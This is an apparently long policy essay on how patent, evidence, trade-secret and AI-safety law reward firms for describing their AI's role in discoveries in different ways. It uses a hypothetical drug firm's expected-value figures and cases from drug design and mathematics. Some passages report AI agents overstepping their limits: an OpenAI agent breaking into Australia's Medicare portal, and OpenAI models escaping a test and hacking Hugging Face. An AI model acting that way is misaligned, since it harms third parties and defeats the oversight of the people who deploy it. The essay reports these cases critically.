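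Two Australian researchers objected to accounts that attribute the breach to the model itself. Dana McKay of RMIT University called the word "misaligned" a bit disingenuous, because developers build these models to overcome obstacles. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said that OpenAI could have prevented the breach by disconnecting its computers from the internet, and that Australia should prosecute. Walsh's criticism is closer to an accusation of negligence than of deliberate hacking. It would suit a civil claim, in which OpenAI's choice of safeguards would matter more than whether anyone wanted the agent to break in. But the claim might be worth little if the breach caused little measurable loss.

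OpenAI's argument that it did not intend or expect the breach also weakens with each incident. The company found the Medicare case while reviewing its models' past behaviour, and has since notified dozens of third parties about harmful activity by its agents. If it gave another agent similar access with as few safeguards, it would struggle to convince a court that it had not foreseen the risk.

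## Which account of its AI pays a firm best, and do firms act accordingly?

Patent offices, investors and judges reward different accounts of what an AI system did, and a firm has to deal with all three. Under simple assumptions, a firm with a valuable patent does best by playing down the AI's role and staying quiet about it in public. Firms follow this pattern only loosely. One AI drug company names people as inventors on its patents while advertising that AI designed its leading drug. In mathematics, where nobody can own a result, some announcements have credited the AI and others have credited a person.

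### What each account is worth to Larkmoor

Suppose a patent on LM-5 would be worth $200 million to Larkmoor, the imaginary drug firm, if it survived every challenge. This and the other figures in the calculation are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding the products gives the expected value, which is what Larkmoor would earn on average if it took the same gamble many times.

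If Larkmoor says accurately that its system designed the molecule and a chemist approved it, the patent has a 30% chance of surviving, so its expected value is 0.3 × $200m = $60m.

If Larkmoor understates the system's part and nobody exposes it, the patent has a 90% chance of surviving, which makes it worth 0.9 × $200m = $180m. The company's records have a 20% chance of exposing the understatement, in which case Larkmoor loses the patent and pays $30m in costs. The expected value is 0.8 × $180m − 0.2 × $30m = $138m.

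Each percentage point added to the chance of exposure costs Larkmoor $2.1m on average, because if exposed, it loses $180m and pays $30m. When that chance is about 57%, understating the AI's role is worth no more than describing it accurately.

If Larkmoor also exaggerates to investors, telling them that the system needs no scientists, it gains $20m in funding but runs a 5% risk of a $50m penalty for AI washing. The exaggeration is therefore worth $17.5m on average. But some competitors also see the claim and suspect that no human invented LM-5. If this raises the chance of exposure to 50%, the value of the patent position falls to 0.5 × $180m − 0.5 × $30m = $75m. This is a loss of $63m, which outweighs the $17.5m gain.

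| Account for the patent office | Publicity | Expected value (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | None | $60m |
| AI's part understated | None | $138m |
| AI's part understated | Autonomy overstated | $92.5m |

The conclusion changes if the publicity hardly affects exposure. Larkmoor gains $17.5m from the publicity, and would lose more than that only if exposure rose by more than about eight percentage points. A private presentation to investors might stay below that limit, while a television interview might not. The conclusion also changes if the patent is worth less than about $31m, because the publicity would then be profitable even if it raised exposure from 20% to 50%. A valuable patent therefore discourages publicity only where one audience is likely to learn what the firm told another.

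Giving contradictory accounts still earns Larkmoor more than the accurate account in the table. A firm that gave the accurate account could also advertise its system's role, since the system did design the molecule. But even if that publicity raised the same $20m, the total would be only $80m.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that exposure always destroys the patent. That may be too harsh, because a court that learned what the system did would still have to apply the ordinary test of conception. If the patent kept its 30% chance after exposure, understating the system's role would be worth $150m, and the probability of exposure would have to reach 80% for the accurate account to be worth as much.

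Which version is more realistic depends on how Larkmoor understated the AI's part. If it only emphasised the chemists' work, the patent might keep that 30% chance. If a chemist swore that the invention was hers when she knew it was not, the chance would probably be lower, and an expected value in dollars does not include her own risk of prison.

The chance of exposure also varies. A competitor will spend more on lawyers to attack a drug that sells well, so the most valuable patents probably face the closest scrutiny. Buyers may look even earlier, and if they followed Atamewan's advice and put a price on uncertainty about who invented something, Larkmoor could lose money on a weak record without going to court. But a patent can earn money for years before anyone challenges it, which makes understating the AI's role more attractive than the calculation suggests.

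Larkmoor could also file a second patent that claims only what people invented. Suppose its chemists devised the process for manufacturing LM-5. A patent on that process has a 90% chance of surviving, and would add $80m if the patent on the molecule failed but nothing otherwise. Filing both raises the value of the accurate account from $60m to about $110m. A firm that understated the AI's part could also file both, but it would gain less from the second patent, and its advantage over the accurate firm would shrink from $78m to about $48m.

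The 30% chance could also improve. Kim and Block (2026) argue in *The Hidden Trap in AI Innovation* that the real risk is being unable to prove what the human invented, rather than using AI. If Larkmoor gave its chemists a real part in the design and kept good records of it, the patent would need only a 69% chance of surviving for an accurate account to match the $138m. Larkmoor could then publicise its system truthfully with less risk to the patent.

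Finally, Larkmoor would have some protection from generic copies even if no human had invented LM-5. After the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient, it generally cannot accept an application for a generic copy for five years, or four if the applicant challenges a patent. The $200m should therefore include only what the patent adds to this protection.

### How a statement to one audience reaches another

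Patent offices generally publish applications 18 months after filing, so a competitor, or anyone else, can easily compare the named inventors with the company's press releases.

A competitor can also use those press releases in court. American courts usually exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts. But under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party's own statement, known as a party admission, is not hearsay when the opposing party offers it. The rule also covers what employees say about matters within their jobs. If Larkmoor's head of research told a reporter that no chemist had thought of LM-5, an accused infringer could put the interview before a jury.

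The rule works in only one direction, so Larkmoor generally could not offer its own press release as proof that a chemist had invented the molecule. The chemist's testimony alone would not be enough either, because courts require other evidence to corroborate an inventor's account of conception. Publicly crediting the system can therefore hurt the patent more than publicly crediting the staff can help it.

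An admission is not conclusive, so Larkmoor could still argue that the head of research was simplifying for a newspaper, or that "the AI designed it" was an informal description and not a statement about conception in patent law. A jury might believe this, especially if the laboratory records supported it.

Judicial estoppel is stricter, because it can bar a party from making an argument at all. In *New Hampshire v. Maine* (2001), New Hampshire claimed a river up to Maine's shore, although it had agreed in court in the 1970s that the border followed the middle of the main channel. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to hear the new claim. It considered whether the two positions were clearly inconsistent, whether a court had accepted the earlier one, and whether the party would gain an unfair advantage by switching.

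Suppose Larkmoor wins a patent suit by persuading a judge that its chemist conceived LM-5. If an injured patient later sues, Larkmoor would have trouble arguing that no person chose the molecule. It could still argue that nobody foresaw the liver damage, because a chemist can conceive a molecule without knowing everything it will do in the body. A press release would not normally lead to estoppel, since no court has relied on it. It is less clear whether statements to a patent office would, because courts sometimes apply estoppel to positions a party has taken before an agency.

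Private records are harder to reuse from one case to another than public statements. A firm may have to hand over its AI logs in a lawsuit, but judges often order the parties to use confidential documents only in that lawsuit. A competitor's lawyers might read every log from the LM-5 project, while the patient's lawyers, in another court, would have to request them separately. Someone suing Larkmoor abroad can also ask an American court to order the firm to produce documents.

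Deleting the logs could make things worse for Larkmoor. If it expected a lawsuit and destroyed the logs to keep them from its opponent, the judge could tell the jury to presume they were unfavourable to Larkmoor. A firm that never kept detailed logs does not face this sanction, but it would lack the records it needs to give an accurate account.

### Keeping the discovery secret

A firm can avoid the conflict between its accounts by not applying for a patent. American law protects a trade secret if the information is valuable because others don't know it and the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. Protection doesn't depend on who or what discovered the information, so a company can own a secret that its AI system found alone. The company could truthfully tell investors that the system had worked alone, as long as doing so didn't reveal the secret.

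Secrecy is a poor choice for a pill like LM-5, but it suits things customers never see. Kim and Block imagine a laboratory that proposes experiments, runs them and learns from the results by itself until it finds a mutation that makes an enzyme twenty times as active. If a company used such an enzyme only inside its factory, to help make a chemical it sold, buyers of the chemical might never learn about the mutation.

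Using the earlier illustrative figures, suppose exclusive use of the enzyme is worth $200m. Secrecy is then worth more than a patent application that describes the AI's role accurately if the secret has more than a 30% chance of lasting. It is worth more than an application that understates the AI's role only if that chance is above 69%.

A trade secret doesn't protect a firm against someone who discovers the same thing independently, and AI may make independent discovery more common. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released a proof of a conjecture from the 1970s that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different. OpenAI released its own proof later that day. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the techniques looked similar (*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). OpenAI may have finished its proof earlier and held it back, so the timing doesn't show how long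 each company needed. But if two firms with similar systems search for the same enzyme, neither can count on being the only one to find it.

A decision to keep a process secret can also be hard to reverse. In *Celanese v. International Trade Commission* (2024), a company had sold a sweetener made by a secret process for more than a year before applying for a patent on the process. The Federal Circuit held that these sales prevented the company from patenting it.

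### One drug company's press releases and patents

Insilico Medicine has described the discovery of its lung drug rentosertib to the public and has also filed patents on drugs of this kind, so its public statements can be compared with its patent filings. In a press release, *First end-to-end generative AI-assisted drug* (2025), Insilico called rentosertib the first experimental drug whose target and compound were both "discovered using generative AI".

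When rentosertib entered phase III trials, Feng Ren, Insilico's co-chief executive, credited AI with a larger role. According to Insilico Medicine, he said the drug came from an AI workflow that had connected its target, TNIK, to the disease and then "used generative chemistry to create a drug candidate". Proffitt (2026) similarly wrote in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* that Insilico had discovered and designed the drug through its Pharma.AI platform. *AI Meets IPF*, a post on the publisher's website Springer Nature Communities, went further and said the target and the drug's design were discovered "entirely using artificial intelligence".

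Insilico's patent filings name people as inventors. In February 2020 it applied for an American patent, *Methods of Inhibiting Kinases* (2020), on ways of blocking TNIK and a related enzyme. The application lists Aleksandr Aliper, Vladimir Aladinskiy and Aleksandrs Zavoronkovs as inventors. Zavoronkovs appears to be Insilico's chief executive, better known as Alex Zhavoronkov. The American patent office granted a patent with that title in August 2023, according to the patent website Trea. Insilico has also filed later applications on TNIK inhibitors, such as *Analogs for the Treatment of Disease* (2024) at the European Patent Office, so the 2020 application may not be the one that protects rentosertib.

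The practice has continued with other drugs. IPqwery's database entry *Insilico Medicine IP Limited* lists five people as inventors on a 2025 application for compounds that block a different enzyme. One of them, Feng Ren, is apparently the executive who credited the AI workflow with rentosertib.

These facts are weak evidence that ownership rules influenced either account, though they look like two accounts for two audiences. An American patent application has to name a human inventor however much the AI did. The 2020 filing came two and a half years before the Federal Circuit ruled against Thaler, so that decision can't explain the names on it. Comparing how the patents and the press releases describe the discovery process would be a better test, because a firm chooses those words more freely than it names inventors.

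The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, either. A person can discover something "using" AI, just as an astronomer can discover a planet using a telescope, and people at Insilico did choose which parts of TNIK the drug should bind to. Bloomberg Government's *How Do You Characterize AI's Contributions in Drug Discovery?* raises the possibility that people who trained the AI model might sometimes count as inventors too. The people named as inventors may therefore have made real contributions. Ren's statement would be more useful to a challenger than the 2025 announcement, because he credits the workflow with creating the candidate.

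Insilico's publicity is also hard to reconcile with the prediction that valuable patents keep firms quiet. A successful new lung drug could be worth far more than Larkmoor's imaginary $200m, yet the company has put AI at the centre of its public account. Its managers may think that publicity adds little risk because a court would rely on laboratory records and give little weight to press releases. Publicity may also be worth more to Insilico than to Larkmoor, since an AI drug company has to persuade investors that its platform can find the next drug as well. The calculation can fit either explanation if its numbers are changed, so it can't predict whether a firm will choose silence or publicity until those numbers are measured.

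### Mathematics, where nobody owns the result

If ownership rules do encourage firms to play down their AI's role, firms should be more willing to credit it where they have nothing to own. Pure mathematics is close to such a field. The copyright in a paper does not cover its theorem, and the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972) that a mathematical procedure for converting numbers from one form to another could not be patented by itself.

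On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper signed "Claude, Anthropic" that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every operation of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space must leave some smaller part of the space in place, and the paper constructs one that doesn't. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that, according to a note at the end of the paper, an internal research model found the proof on November 14. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed the argument and worked with Claude on the wording. The paper also acknowledges that Claude read a construction from a recent OpenAI result while working on the proof.

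This note would be very damaging in a patent dispute because it credits the solution to the model and describes the people's role as mainly confirming it, which does not make anyone an inventor. But Anthropic had no patent on the theorem to lose, and it gave away most of whatever copyright it had by releasing the paper and the computer-checked proof under a licence that lets anyone reuse them (Go Check Yourself, *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026).

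Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song were equally frank about *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), which they posted on November 23. The paper gives a faster way to find the shortest set of links that connects all the points in a network. In a passage Aaronson quotes, they wrote that AI had "entirely generated" the main ideas, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own work was to check the result, then simplify and clarify it. They used OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, so they were not advertising a system of their own.

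A firm could more plausibly own an algorithm than a theorem about infinite-dimensional spaces. A company might, for example, try to patent a network-planning product that used the new method. If the authors sought such a patent themselves, a competitor could quote their paper against them, so their frankness carried a risk, though probably a small one.

Other cases in mathematics fit this pattern less well. In August 2026, Anthropic credited a research version of Claude with progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, and said that two staff mathematicians had validated the work. In November, when the hypothesis itself was resolved, ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) credited a mathematician at Anthropic, working "with the help of" Claude. In December the company credited Claude again, for the invariant subspace proof. Nobody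 could own any of these results, so ownership rules can't explain why the credit changed. The mathematician may have contributed more to the November proof, or ABC News may have preferred a story about a person.

A firm can also give an inaccurate account of its AI when it has nothing to own. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. RTVE's *El "juego de ecuaciones" que acercó a matemáticos españoles* (2026) reports that the company then corrected its announcement and recognised the contribution of two researchers, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The headline quotes the claim that "the method is ours". OpenAI had no patent that could restrain its publicity, but it seems to have been restrained by experts who could recognise their own method and who got a correction within days.

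### Other explanations for the difference

The simplest alternative explanation is that the systems did different amounts of the work. An AI model can search for a proof and have a computer check each step, with no physical experiments. Rentosertib needed people to make molecules, test them and run clinical trials. Insilico's application also dates from 2020, while the two mathematics papers are from late 2026, when AI systems were far more capable. Even if every firm had described its system accurately, the drug company would probably have credited people more than the mathematicians did.

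Publication rules also affect who appears as an author. Many journals refuse to list AI systems, but Anthropic posted its paper on the code-sharing site GitHub, which has no such rule. Khanna, Putterman and Song used an academic preprint server, listed only themselves and credited the AI in the text. Readers can therefore learn little about how much the AI did for each paper from the difference between the author lists, just as they can learn little about how a drug was designed from the human names on its patent.

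Publicity could account for much of the rest. Anthropic sells access to Claude, and a famous problem solved under Claude's name is a good advertisement. The same motive explains why Insilico stresses AI in its press releases, even if patent law plays no part. Publicity explains the spanning tree paper less well, because the researchers might have gained more prestige by claiming the ideas as their own. They may have been following the academic custom of saying where an idea came from.

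Ownership rules probably still have some influence on what firms say. Lawyers advise clients not to describe AI as the decision-maker in their patents, and presumably some clients follow that advice. But comparing drugs with mathematics can't measure that influence, because the two fields differ in too many other ways.

No published study appears to have tested whether the rulings changed what firms say about their AI. A researcher could collect patent descriptions and press releases about the same drugs, from before and after the USPTO changed its guidance in November 2025. If the rules matter, firms that depend on American patents should have given their scientists more credit in them after the change, while firms that rely on secrecy should have changed less. German law requires less of a human inventor, but comparing American with German filings would be harder because companies often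 file nearly the same text in both countries.

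## Do these incentives change human oversight and what the public learns about AI?

A firm that wants to own its AI's output has a reason to keep people involved. But ownership depends on people contributing ideas, which they can do even if they can't check or stop the system. Because the rules credit only people, patents and copyright registrations are poor evidence of what AI can do. California and the European Union now require AI developers to report on their systems more directly, although the public sees only some of those reports.

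### Will firms keep people involved?

The hopeful view is that patent law encourages human oversight. If Larkmoor can patent LM-5 only by showing that a chemist conceived it, the company has a reason to let her study the candidates, reject some and write down why. She might then notice that one resembles a compound known to damage the liver. Without that requirement, Larkmoor might save her time and let the system choose. The invention records that lawyers recommend could also help investigators after an accident.

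Sceptics expect firms to add a person whose role is nominal. A chemist, for example, would receive the title of lead inventor, approve whatever the system proposed and sign the declaration. The patent office would not check what she had done, and a competitor would find it hard to prove in court that her role was nominal.

Which of these happens probably depends on what is at stake. Two weeks of the chemist's time might cost $10,000. If a patent on LM-5 is worth $200 million, as in the earlier example, that expense is worthwhile even if the chemist's work raises the patent's chance of surviving by only a hundredth of a percentage point. For a patent that nobody is likely to challenge, or an illustration that nobody is likely to copy, a human involved in name only costs less and protects the firm almost as well. No published study appears to have measured whether ownership rules have changed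 how closely people supervise AI.

The hopeful view also applies only to work that a firm wants to patent or copyright. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was researching medical spending. Nobody needed to patent the findings, so patent law gave OpenAI no reason to have a person watch the agent. A firm that keeps its AI's discoveries as trade secrets doesn't need a human inventor either.

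### Contributing ideas and keeping control

Suppose a Larkmoor chemist draws the complete structure of LM-5, gives it to the system for testing and goes on holiday for three weeks. She is the inventor, although nobody supervised the system while she was away. Now suppose a safety officer at another company reads every order that an AI system sends to the laboratory and cancels one for a nerve agent. He has controlled the system and may have prevented a disaster, but he hasn't invented anything.

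Patent law rewards only the chemist's contribution to the invention. Conception is complete once she has the whole invention in mind, but someone has to supervise the system for as long as it runs. A patent on LM-5 also requires a human contribution only to LM-5. Over five rounds, Larkmoor's system ordered more than a thousand other molecules, any of which might have been toxic or explosive. The company needs no human contribution to those molecules unless it wants to patent them.

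Copyright law has the same gap. An editor who checks every fact in an AI-written report and finds no errors has done useful work, but she hasn't written any of the expression. If she rewrites the introduction, her employer owns the copyright in the new introduction, even if she leaves a false dosage in the results.

Contributing to an invention and overseeing the AI system can still support each other. A chemist who understands why a molecule works is better placed to notice when the system makes a mistake. But she also needs time to look for mistakes, access to the test results and the authority to stop the project, and a patent requires none of these.

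### The moral crumple zone

When a complex system fails, the public or a court may hold a person responsible who had little control over what happened. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares people who work with automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She studied several high-profile accidents and the media coverage of them. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, blaming the person protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

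A moral crumple zone can arise by accident, unlike the crumple zone that designers deliberately build into a car. Firms often reassure people that a "human in the loop" can always overrule the machine. University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'* notes that sharing control is more complicated in practice, especially when assigning accountability.

At Larkmoor, the patent file could put the chemist in this position. It names her as the person who conceived LM-5, and her signed declaration and dated notes support that. If the drug injures patients, the same documents make her an obvious person to blame, even if all she did was read a summary and approve the only molecule the system offered. California's AB 316 stops a firm from blaming its AI, but not from blaming an employee.

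Larkmoor would probably still have to pay any damages, but the chemist could lose her job and her reputation. A careful judge would distinguish inventing a molecule from deciding that it was safe to sell, but newspapers might not. If the chemist had exaggerated her part in the invention, she would find it awkward to explain how little she had done.

This is a prediction about inventors. There appears to be no known case in which a firm named someone as the inventor of an AI-designed product and that person was then blamed when it failed.

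### Who people blame when AI is an agent or a tool

In October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, an AI-generated portrait, for $432,500, more than forty times its estimate. Christie's had advertised the picture as "not the product of a human mind", but a Paris art collective called Obvious had selected, printed and marketed it. Obvious had apparently lightly adapted code by a young artist, Robbie Barrat, who received none of the money.

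*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments on how people divide responsibility, with the sale as their starting point. People recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small tasks, read a story about an artwork and rated how responsible each party involved in making it was, from 1 to 7. In half the stories the work sold for $400,000, and in the other half it broke copyright law and led to a $400,000 fine.

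In the first experiment, which had 127 participants, those who saw the AI system as more humanlike than average gave it a responsibility score of 4.75, while the others gave it 3.03. This was only a correlation, so the second experiment randomly assigned its 320 participants different descriptions of the system. Some read about a tool called ImageBrush that carried out an artist's simple commands, and others read about SARA, which "creatively plans and envisions new artworks" with minor help from an artist.

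The table shows how much the answers changed, in standard deviations, when the story described an agent instead of a tool. These changes were calculated from the paper's test statistics, assuming the two groups were about the same size. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| | Responsibility | Share of the $400,000 prize or fine |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system | +0.29 | Not eligible |
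| The artist who used it | −0.38 | −0.60 |
| The technologist who built it | +0.35 | +0.49 |

Describing the AI as an agent thus moved responsibility from its user to both its developer and the machine, although the artist remained the person participants held most responsible overall. After an accident, a company that rents its AI could benefit from that description because it would shift blame to the firm that built the system. Larkmoor built its own system, so the description would shift blame from its chemists to its engineers, within the same company.

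The artist planned the work in one story and the AI planned it in the other, so the stories differed in more than wording. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of humanlike language from that of agent-like behaviour. The experiment suggests that a firm can shift blame by persuading people that the system did the planning, but it doesn't prove that a firm can do so just by rewording the same facts. Nearly half of those who began the second experiment dropped out or were excluded, and answers about art may not apply to medicine.

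The closest follow-up with a similar design is *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, from November 2024. Its 1,802 participants, from the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore, judged a person who had produced something helpful or harmful with a standard language model, with one trained on that person's own earlier writing, or without AI.

Participants generally gave people more credit for a helpful result if the model had learned from their own writing. For harmful results, the type of model made no significant difference to blame, with a partial exception in China. If the same were true of companies, a firm could gain credit by stressing its people's contribution without taking on more blame. But British participants blamed people more for a harmful result produced with any language model than for one produced without.

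### Two European rules about the human's role

The EU's AI Act contains two rules that depend on a person's involvement, and neither requires the person to contribute ideas. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help these people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. More autonomous systems require stronger oversight.

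Article 14 does not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed it to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring, education and policing, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Drug design is not on the Act's list of high-risk areas, so Article 14 probably would not apply to Larkmoor's system even after those dates.

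Even where the article applies, an overseer could have all these powers and never use them. A recruiter with a working override button might accept every rejection the software proposed. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, a practitioner complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea". The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, where two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

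The other rule, in Article 50, has applied since August 2, 2026. A firm that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about a matter of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) explains what a review has to involve:

- Someone with relevant knowledge must examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check the facts.
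- A spelling check, a cursory approval or a review by another AI system is not enough.
- If AI makes substantive changes after the reviewer has signed off, the exemption no longer applies.
- The firm must publish the name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, which can be a company.

Breaking the rule can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

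Suppose Larkmoor's system writes an article about kidney disease for the company's website. The company can publish it without a label if a chemist checks its claims against the medical evidence, but not if she only corrects the commas. Larkmoor therefore has a commercial reason to pay for a proper check, because a label can put readers off. Raj, Berg and Seamans found in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* that people persistently value creative writing less when AI generated it, though readers may care less about who wrote a medical article.

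| Rule | What the person has to do | Is it enough to check the result and approve it unchanged? |
|---|---|---|
| US patent law | Conceive the invention | Usually not |
| US copyright law | Create some of the expression or arrange it creatively | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Understand the system and be able to override or stop it | Yes, if she could also have refused |
| AI Act, Article 50 exemption | Examine the substance and check the facts | Yes, if someone also takes editorial responsibility |

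Article 50 comes closest to rewarding the kind of attention that catches mistakes. But it rewards human review by letting firms omit any mention of the AI, so readers get a more reliable text and learn less about how the firm produced it. Readers can't always tell from the text itself whether AI wrote it. Kamper et al. (2025) cite an experiment in which people did worse than chance at identifying AI-generated poems.

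No amount of human review removes the duty to disclose deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images, audio or video that could mislead people. The European Commission says that labelling a deepfake does not in itself affect whether it can have copyright. A European firm can therefore disclose that it used AI without automatically giving up its copyright claim.

### Patents and registrations as evidence of what AI can do

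The US patent office rejects applications that name an AI system as the inventor, so the number of such patents would be zero however capable AI became. A policymaker therefore couldn't use that number to track AI's progress, even though patents are public, dated and detailed.

Counting the human inventors named on patents doesn't show how much AI contributed. Suppose AI designs the main compound in 5 of 100 new drug patents one year and in 60 of 100 two years later. If each patent names a chemist as the inventor, the patent register looks the same in both years. The technical descriptions may not show the change either, because applicants have to explain how to make and use an invention but not how it was discovered.

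The record is also late and incomplete. Applications are published after an 18-month delay, so many of those that appeared in early December 2026 date from about June 2025. Discoveries that firms keep secret never appear.

American copyright registrations are somewhat more informative, because applicants must disclose AI-generated material. But a note that AI generated the pictures in a book does not show whether the artist wrote one prompt or six hundred. The number of registrations that mention AI can also rise because applicants have learned the rules or because more people use AI, even if the systems haven't improved.

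These records could lead policymakers to underestimate or overestimate what AI can do. A minister who saw only human inventors listed might conclude that AI was still just a research tool and put off decisions about research jobs or safety. Another might read South Africa's unexamined patent for DABUS as official confirmation that a machine had been inventing since 2018. Press releases would not correct the error, since firms have their own reasons to exaggerate their systems' autonomy.

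Logs and sworn testimony from a patent lawsuit would be better evidence of what a system did in one project. But few patents reach court, and those that do are unlikely to be typical.

### What AI developers have to report

Developers can measure a system's abilities directly by testing how far it gets on tasks without help. In 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic listed the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that would trigger stricter safeguards. Ownership rules matter less here, because a firm seldom wants a patent on a model's answer to a test. But the developer usually chooses the tests and writes the report, and it may want a high score to impress investors or a low one to reassure a regulator.

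California restricts what developers can say about the most serious dangers. SB 53 (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and, with each new model, summaries of their risk assessments.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A false claim that a model could not carry out a cyberattack by itself might therefore break the law, but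 a claim that a chemist invented a molecule would normally fall outside this prohibition.

A developer has a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Otherwise, a large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only California's attorney general can seek. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is less than half an hour's sales. The original bill would have allowed penalties of up to $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

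According to the same analysis, legislators removed assessments of developers' internally used models from the public disclosure rules. Large developers now send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually every three months, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests. These internal models may do the most autonomous research, so the public could miss some of the most relevant information.

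Large developers can't stay silent about risk in the reports that California's SB 53 requires. A commenter on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* objects that a ban on misleading statements encourages companies to avoid talking about risk, which may be true of interviews and blog posts.

The reporting rules in SB 53, California's first AI safety law, have already missed an important incident. In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) found that SB 53 did not apply. Most of the law's categories of reportable incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state in August to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

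Companies that mislead the public about safety may face other legal claims. In November 2026, the California Attorney General's Office announced a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the allegations include deceptive safety claims. No court has ruled on the allegations.

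The EU's main penalties concern what developers tell officials. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*). The grounds include answering a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, even through negligence. A company with $20 billion in turnover could be fined up to $600 million. The fines for misleading national authorities are smaller, with a maximum that starts at €7.5 million (Hannes Snellman, *CHAPTER XII*).

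European officials can therefore punish a developer that leaves out an important fact when asked about it. But the officials have to know what to ask, and the public may never see the answer.

### Reporting high autonomy and a human inventor

Suppose Larkmoor trained a model large enough to come under SB 53. It tells California that its system can plan and run a month of laboratory work without help, and tells the patent office that a chemist conceived LM-5. Both statements can be true, because a system that can work without help may not have done so in a particular project.

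They can also both be true if the system worked autonomously on LM-5 itself. The chemist might have thought of the complete molecule before the system spent a month testing it alone. As in the AZT case, she would still be the inventor. Or Larkmoor could credit the system with the molecule and patent only a manufacturing process that the chemist had invented.

The two accounts conflict when they concern the same step. If Larkmoor told California that its system had designed LM-5 and that no chemist had thought of the structure, it could hardly tell the American patent office that a chemist had conceived the molecule first. It would have to rely on the untested argument that she conceived it when she recognised what the system had produced. The accounts would be easier to reconcile under Germany's more lenient test.

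A competitor might use a public safety report, like a press release, to challenge the patent. This gives Larkmoor a reason to publish general test scores and leave out its most impressive real projects. Larkmoor could be more candid in the confidential summaries about internal use, although a court might still order it to produce its own copies.

SB 53 also gives firms a reason to say that a person supervised their model. A cyberattack by a model meets the crimes and cyberattacks part of the law's definition of catastrophic risk only if there was "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The law does not define "meaningful", so a company could argue that an attack did not qualify because an employee had approved the model's plan, even without reading it. That argument should fail, and the attack might count anyway if the model had evaded control.

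A firm could also understate its system's autonomy to both the patent office and a safety regulator. The patent office would be more likely to grant the patent, and the regulator might require less oversight, since rules such as Article 14 of the EU AI Act link the amount of oversight to the level of autonomy. The two accounts would agree, so comparing them would not reveal the understatement. An official would have to test the system or find out what the firm had told its investors.

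## Which legal reforms would make an accurate account pay?

A firm benefits from describing AI's role accurately when it gets the same rights whether it credits a person or a machine, or when it is likely to be caught and punished for a false account. None of the six main proposals achieves this alone. The most promising combination would let owners apply for patents without naming an inventor and require them to state separately how they used AI. Even then, firms could gain by exaggerating their systems' autonomy to investors.

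### Applying without an inventor

In 2026 Jorge Goldstein and David Holman, lawyers at the American patent firm Sterne Kessler, proposed letting the owner of an invention patent it without saying who invented it. They fear that courts will otherwise cancel patents on inventions that AI completed, since nobody can correct such a patent by adding the machine. Their plan would change the Patent Act in three ways:

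- Sections 100(f) and (g), which define an inventor as an "individual", would say "inventive entity" instead, so that a machine could count. Section 135, on applicants who took an idea from someone else, would change to match.
- Congress would repeal section 115, which requires applicants to name the inventors and the inventors to sign an oath or declaration. It would also remove the oath from section 116, on joint inventions.
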